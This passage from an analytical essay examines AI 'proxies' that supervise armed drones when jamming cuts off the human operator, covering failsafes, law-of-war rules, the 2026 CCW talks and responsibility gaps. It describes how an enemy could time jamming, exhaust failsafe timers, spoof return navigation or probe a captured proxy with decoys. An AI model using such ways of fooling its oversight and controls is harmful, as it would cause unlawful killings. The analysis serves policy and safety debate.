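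A full withdrawal is also hard to reverse. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently, and *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) found relatively little work on switching back. Keeping the backup in control is acceptable for a jammed drone with a confirmed fault, since nobody can inspect it in flight, but it makes each false alarm more harmful.

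### When the enemy controls the trigger

Unlike the terrain that triggers an aircraft's ground-collision system, an enemy can choose when the proxy takes over by choosing when to start jamming. A defender could leave the link alone while the drone crosses open country, then jam it when the drone reaches a village where soldiers and civilians are mixed together. The proxy would then take over in the situation the enemy judged most difficult for it. Tests that used blackouts at random moments would therefore give overly optimistic results.

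The enemy can also exploit the failsafe. If the drone goes home after 20 minutes without supervision, a jammer that runs for 21 minutes protects the target. Smoke or contradictory decoys might produce the ambiguous information that Feldman and colleagues want to treat as grounds for withdrawal. Russian drones turn back when jammed, and one Ukrainian unit already exploits this by jamming them on and off until they run out of fuel. Varying the time limit from flight to flight would make the response less predictable, but a patient enemy could keep jamming.

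A failsafe that triggers less easily would be harder for an enemy to set off, but it would leave the proxy in charge for longer in situations the enemy has arranged. Designers can't remove this trade-off by tuning a threshold, but they can limit the damage by giving the proxy only the power to veto attacks. An enemy who puts the proxy in charge can then only choose which human-ordered attacks it oversees.

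The route home is another weakness. The American RQ-170 that Iran displayed in December 2011 had been operating over Afghanistan near the Iranian border. Iranian officials said they had captured it by cyber warfare and later claimed to have decoded its onboard data. *Case Studies in Risk for UAS* lists competing explanations for its loss, including false satellite signals, intrusion into the control system, physical damage and a simple failure.

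If the satellite-signal account is correct, the case shows how an enemy might hijack a withdrawal by using false signals to make a drone that navigates home by satellite land in the wrong place. If the drone failed on its own, the case shows only that an enemy may recover a drone mostly intact. In either case, an enemy with a captured copy of the proxy could test decoys on it thousands of times before the next battle. A timer could destroy the drone after a long loss of contact, but an enemy could then trigger the destruction by jamming its communications.

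Feldman and colleagues recognise that an enemy who manipulated a few weapons could force an army to withdraw the whole system and inspect it. They cite a campaign in 1023 in which saboteurs drugged the drinking water of Mahmud of Ghazni's war elephants. The elephants rampaged through his camp and he ordered them killed, but their mahouts led them into the forest to recover. The example suggests that a skilled supervisor is better than a crude emergency rule. When communications are jammed, however, the supervisor is itself a learned model, and the same enemy may have found a way to fool it.

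### When stopping causes harm

Whether stopping is safe depends on what the machine is doing, though designers often treat it as the safe choice. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, examined remotely driven cars that brake to a standstill when they lose their connection. They took about 186,000 moments from recordings of urban traffic in which one vehicle was following another, and simulated the front vehicle braking suddenly. When the driver behind took 2 seconds to react, the vehicles collided in 49 or 73 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers modelled that driver. Gentler braking reduced the figures to 19 and 35 per cent.

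These percentages show that a fallback can itself create danger, which applies directly to an uncrewed truck in a military convoy and much less to a lone drone. They are not crash rates for real roads, because many of the moments came from the same pairs of vehicles and the simulation did not account for how often a connection fails with another car close behind.

The US Navy had a related problem with drone boats. In a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another struck its side, leapt over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the collision that Reuters obtained. Weeks earlier, according to Reuters, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the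 support boat's captain from the water.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Reuters reported no jamming, and the first boat stalled by accident, so a failsafe did not cause the collision. But the collision illustrates a danger of stopping a whole group of weapons at once. Other boats could hit a stationary boat they haven't detected, and jamming could block the message that it has stopped. Planners could reduce the risk by giving each vehicle its own withdrawal route, separated from the others by distance or altitude.

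A failsafe should treat stopping an attack and stopping the vehicle as separate commands. A drone can usually hold its fire at once, but it still needs somewhere to go. A quadcopter can hover or land, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup might be to circle in clear airspace. A drone that is itself the weapon also reaches a point after which it can't avoid the target. If it flies at 25 metres per second and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it needs about 31 metres to stop. The failsafe has to make its last check farther from the target than that, so the software has time to react.

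## Whether a copy of human judgement counts as human judgement

Even if a proxy copied its operator accurately, coped with jamming and stopped when it should, the weapon it supervised could still kill people while no person was watching. Feldman and colleagues accept that this oversight is indirect, calling it a semblance of human oversight that preserves the "ethos" of a human in the loop. But they also claim that operators and their proxies ensure "appropriate levels of human judgement", the standard in American policy. This stronger claim depends on what makes a judgement human in law and moral philosophy.

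### How American policy would classify the weapon

Under Directive 3000.09, the weapon in the 2024 proposal is autonomous even when its link works, but it counts as supervised because an operator can intervene. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a proxy can't keep the weapon supervised once jamming cuts the operator off. While jammed, the weapon appears to be autonomous and unsupervised, with or without a proxy.

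A drone designed to let its proxy start attacks, even occasionally, would generally need the Pentagon's senior review. The exemption for defending bases and vehicles probably wouldn't help, because it covers weapons that an operator supervises. If the same proxy could only veto attacks on targets that a person has marked, a human would have selected every target, so the weapon would remain semi-autonomous and could go through the ordinary approval process.

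Horowitz's reading of the directive leaves room for approval, because it lets a commander and an operator supply the necessary human judgement before launch. They could do the same for a weapon without a proxy. A proxy might help a weapon pass review if tests showed that it reduced the weapon's mistakes, but it would not add to the human judgement the commander and operator had already exercised. The pending update of the directive could change these definitions.

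### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with some limits that would apply however well a proxy imitated its operator. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage such weapons being used in realistic combat without seriously endangering civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would exclude a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers, which can become a lawful target but may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

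Under these rules, a proxy could let a drone attack the rocket launcher beside the barn, but not the barn itself or soldiers sheltering inside. The limits would bar autonomous weapons from many of the cases where a proxy's tacit skill would matter most, such as telling refugees from a military convoy. The ICRC also wants to prohibit using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Whether a proxy meets that condition depends on how it performs in tests.

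Human Rights Watch focuses on what people must still be able to do. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged governments to keep several measures in a draft UN text on autonomous weapons:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on the type of target, area, time, scale and number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters
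- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

A proxy could work within limits that people fixed before launch, but it could not switch to a model with wider targeting, because that would change the mission parameters. A failsafe might provide a way to deactivate the weapon, but Docherty wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", so she would probably not accept software as a substitute for a person.

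### The text agreed in September 2026

On 5 September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text setting out elements that governments could use in a later agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The convention restricts or bans weapons considered indiscriminate or too harmful.

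The text classifies a weapon by what it can do. In a United Nations transcript of the previous day's meeting, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that a system's design purpose and primary function do not determine its classification. He distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A drone that can hunt launchers under a proxy would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when its communications are not jammed.

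The wording on human control changed more than once. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September this had become "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer modified "control". Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a proxy can supply neither the control nor the judgement. The proxy's supporters would have to argue that people exercised enough of both before the link failed.

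Türkiye's position helps that argument. Its delegate told the meeting on 4 September that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. She added that weapons could still perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. But the functions she named, self-protection and navigation, are easier to justify than choosing a target.

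The draft of 3 September also qualified part of the passage on human judgement with the words "as feasible". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's discussion, Sri Lanka's delegate warned that the phrase could legitimise unmonitored algorithms in intense fighting, on the grounds that monitoring them was not feasible. Heavy jamming is an obvious example of conditions in which monitoring may not be feasible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots feared that governments would treat the measures for human control as options to choose from.

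On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours making further changes to the text behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. A proxy approving new targets under jamming could not have met that requirement, although a drone with target lock could have, so the deletion removed one of the clearest obstacles to letting a proxy approve attacks.

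According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Another United Nations transcript records that Pakistan's delegate had explained earlier in the week why those four words mattered. The delegate said that a person can judge beforehand whether using a weapon will be lawful only if its behaviour is predictable and consistent, and that investigators must be able to trace and explain what it did to hold someone accountable afterwards.

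If an operator can't anticipate what her proxy will do when smoke covers a road, she exercises little judgement about that situation by switching it on. The proxy's behaviour is harder to anticipate because it keeps learning, so she may have assessed an earlier version. One proposed paragraph would have extended legal reviews to later changes in how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A proxy that learned every day might then have needed a new review every day, unless engineers paused its learning between reviews. The United States said it could not accept the paragraph as drafted, and Russia wanted it deleted.

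Some governments' positions would give them more room to count a proxy as a form of control. American officials argued in 2025 that "human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia's delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance but said each state should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

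In November 2026 governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For now, a proxy's legal position depends mainly on existing law of war and national policy.

### Checking a target after the link fails

The existing duty of precaution includes checking that a target is lawful. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, divides this check into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the particular person or object. Sari argues that nobody can fully fulfil the duty when switching on an autonomous weapon, because the duty concerns the actual target.

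People can do part of the work in advance by choosing the class of targets, building the profile the software will match and setting the confidence it must reach, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out. For the drone looking for launchers, a commander might decide that enemy launchers are lawful targets and require 90 per cent confidence before an attack. But nobody has yet checked that the vehicle the drone finds in a field is a launcher and not a farm machine.

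When communications are jammed, only software can finish the check. A proxy could make the check safer by comparing several models or detecting signs of civilians that the battlefield AI missed, but the final check would still not be human. A proxy is one way to improve the check if the law allows software to complete it, but even a perfect copy of the operator's judgement would not be enough if the law requires a person to make the final legal assessment.

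### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define control in a way that does not require a person to operate the system directly. They set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

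Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that either condition is met. An operator who approves a strike within two seconds from a blurred picture may have no chance to respond to the reasons against it. A proxy could in principle respond to those reasons better, so this definition is fairer to proxies than one that only requires a human to be present.

A proxy can match the operator's decisions without responding to her reasons, as the one that relied on her camera zoom did. It can therefore fail at tracking, even though it seems well suited to the task because engineers train it to change its decision when she would change hers. Testers could look for this failure with pairs of scenes that differ only in a morally important fact. One scene might show people carrying stretchers into a barn, and the other the same people carrying hay. A proxy that ignores stretchers would fail every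 such pair, even if it agreed with the operator almost all the time because stretchers seldom appear.

Passing such tests would show that the proxy responds to reasons it can detect, but it still couldn't respond to reasons that arise elsewhere after the link fails. If jamming begins at 11.50 and the two sides agree on a ceasefire at noon, the operator has an overwhelming reason to stop attacking but can't tell the proxy, which continues to follow the judgements people made before 11.50. A time limit would help only if the planner had happened to set it to expire by noon.

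Tracing is harder still because knowledge is divided among several people. The engineers know how they trained the proxy but may not know where a commander will send it, and the commander may not understand its weaknesses. The operator knows why she made her own decisions, but not necessarily what the network learned from them. If the proxy learned from 20 operators, its decision may not resemble any one person's.

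Rehearsals could bring the knowledge together by showing a commander how the proxy handles blackouts, how it fails and where it performs badly, so that she can understand the risk of using it. To keep that understanding current, the armed forces would have to stop the proxy from learning between approved versions or tell her what had changed. For tracing, she needs to know enough to decide whether to rely on the proxy in a particular village, but she does not have to predict its every decision.

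### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules. They think it requires abilities that robots can't have, such as moral imagination or perceiving facts as moral considerations. Imitation learning avoids part of this argument because nobody has to write down the rules that an operator follows. Purves and colleagues could reply that a network trained on the operator's decisions still lacks the abilities that produced them, however well it performs in tests.

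They then suppose they are wrong about the machine's performance. They argue that even if a machine made the same choices as a good moral agent, or better ones, it would not make them for the right reasons. One of their examples is a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He attacks only lawful targets, and never disproportionately. His actions match those of a decent soldier, but something is morally wrong with them. A machine doesn't share his hatred, but it doesn't act out of concern for justice or human life either.

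This means that even if a proxy always agreed with its operator, its decisions would not count as human judgement. An operator might stop an attack when she sees people carrying stretchers, because they are probably helping the wounded. The proxy would stop the same attack because training has adjusted its network to output "stop" in similar scenes. The wounded would be equally safe in both cases, but only the operator would be acting out of concern for them.

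In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard replies that the machine makes no genuine decision of its own and that the people who program and deploy it make the decisions. If he is right, critics should examine those people's reasons, as they would for a missile. The argument is stronger for the proxy than for a missile, because the proxy learned from someone who did act for moral reasons.

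That claim is strongest when the new case closely resembles the old ones. If an operator has repeatedly refused to attack near stretchers, the proxy's next refusal follows her policy. Similarly, a will puts a person's choices into effect after death. But a proxy may face a choice the operator never considered, such as whether to attack a launcher that is also blocking an ambulance. Her earlier reasons may have shaped the network, but she never weighed them in this case.

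Another reply is that the law of war mostly concerns conduct, not motives. A soldier who spares civilians only to avoid prison still obeys the law. The argument of Purves and colleagues therefore does not show that a proxy would be illegal. Nor does it show that armed forces should reject one whatever its benefits. They argue that the machine's choices are deficient in one respect, which other considerations could outweigh. If a proxy prevented many civilian deaths, it would be hard to justify rejecting it only because it lacked the right motive.

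The objection is weaker against a proxy that can only veto attacks, because a person has chosen the target for human reasons and the proxy can only hold fire. The basis for the proxy's decision matters more when it starts an attack that nobody ordered.

### Who answers for the copy

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human who did this could face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers whether the programmer, the commander or the machine should answer for the weapon's attack. The programmer may have warned the army about the weapon's limits and could not have predicted everything it would learn. The commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible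 for such deaths, so he concludes that using the weapon would be unethical.

This is known as the responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias applied to learning machines in 2004. With a proxy, the operator whose judgement it copied could also be held responsible. Feldman and colleagues make her accountable for evaluating how effective and proportionate the models are. They support this with the old legal principle of scienter, under which the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous is liable for the injuries it causes.

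The English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) illustrates this principle. A small dog ran at a group of elephants, and one of them chased it and knocked over a booth, injuring a performer inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was tame but still held the circus liable. The law classed elephants as dangerous, so the injured woman did not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

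Under a similar rule, victims of a proxy's mistakes would not need to work out which engineer or operator was at fault. Rebecca Crootof proposed something close to this in *War Torts* (2016), arguing that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In the elephant case, the circus company, which kept the animal and profited from it, was liable. In an army, the closest equivalent is the state, not an operator who was ordered to work with a particular proxy.

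Compensation also differs from blame. A court can order a circus to pay for an accident without finding that it did anything wrong, but convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Command responsibility doesn't easily apply to a proxy's actions either, because it covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a proxy is not a person who can commit a crime.

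The operator can still answer for her own conduct. In the invented mission, she learned by telephone at minute 14 that farmers were moving machinery, and jamming began three minutes later. If the drone had then attacked a tractor, investigators could reasonably ask why she had left the proxy free to attack when it lacked this important information. They could also ask whether she had trained it carelessly or ignored its earlier mistakes. If she had done none of these things, it would be unfair to blame her for an attack that she did not choose, could not foresee and could not stop.

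Holding an operator responsible for what her proxy does could make her what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator with little control over a machine can likewise absorb blame that belongs to the organisation behind it. Feldman and colleagues increase this risk when they assign the duty of shutting down a failing AI to "the Operator or their proxy". A proxy can shut the AI down, but only a person or an institution can be held responsible if it doesn't.

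A commander who knowingly accepts a measured risk is a better candidate for responsibility. Suppose the proxy made 1 serious mistake per 100 blackouts in tests, and she sends 200 drones that she expects the enemy to jam. She should expect about two serious mistakes. She can't know which flights will go wrong, but she can answer for judging that the mission justified the risk. The people who ran the tests can answer for the accuracy of the figure. This narrows Sparrow's gap considerably, although it may still leave nobody guilty of a particular killing.

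### The soldier out of contact

The best defence of the proxy compares it to soldiers who lose contact with their commanders. When a patrol's radio fails, its soldiers keep fighting, still partly guided by their commanders' judgement through their orders, the rules of engagement and years of exercises. Much of what they do under fire is drill, practised so that they don't have to reason it out each time. Commanders can't approve each shot, but they still answer for how they trained the soldiers and where they sent them. If training can enable a patrol to apply the army's judgement when out of contact, it might also enable a proxy to apply an operator's judgement.

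The proxy may have some advantages. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has argued that robots could follow the law of war better than soldiers do, partly because they would not act out of anger or fear for their lives. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that approaches too quickly, while a machine can wait because losing a drone is far less serious than losing a person. Engineers can also test a proxy on thousands of simulated cases, far more than any recruit could work through.

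Defenders can add that critics should compare a proxy with what an army would otherwise use, not with an attentive operator with a perfect link. A drone with target lock might hit a truck that has stopped beside a clinic, and an army that withdrew its drones might shell the road instead. Sending the drone home may let a rocket launcher fire on a town. Suppose shelling would kill civilians in 10 of 1,000 missions and proxy-supervised drones would in 2. Refusing the proxy because its judgement was not human would then mean accepting civilian deaths in 8 more missions.

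This is a serious argument, and it justifies using the proxy if the figures are right, but it does not show that the proxy exercises human judgement. A device can reduce deaths without exercising judgement, as a seat belt does. The case for the proxy also depends on the alternative. If a drone that loses contact can return safely and nobody faces an immediate attack, the proxy has to do better than one that flies home without killing anyone.

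The comparison with a soldier fails because a recruit starts training already knowing what pain, fear and death are, and can connect a new situation with that knowledge. If soldiers who have never trained near a clinic see people carrying stretchers into a barn, they can work out that the barn is now being used as a clinic. A current general-purpose AI model could often do the same, but a proxy that has learned only from an operator's past decisions has no such general understanding.

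Soldiers out of contact also remain responsible for what they do. They must refuse a clearly unlawful order, even if refusing goes against their training, and a court can try them if they obey it. They can take prisoners or explain afterwards why they fired. A proxy could refuse an attack if its designers gave it that ability, and could keep a detailed log, but it can't bear guilt. When a drone controlled by a proxy loses contact, no one who can be held to account remains with the weapon.

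Soldiers who go through the same training still differ from one another, so if one mistakes a surrender for an attack, another may shout at him to stop. Drones that all carry the same proxy lack this check. If the proxy misidentifies surrender, they could kill unlawfully in the same way wherever they lose their links.
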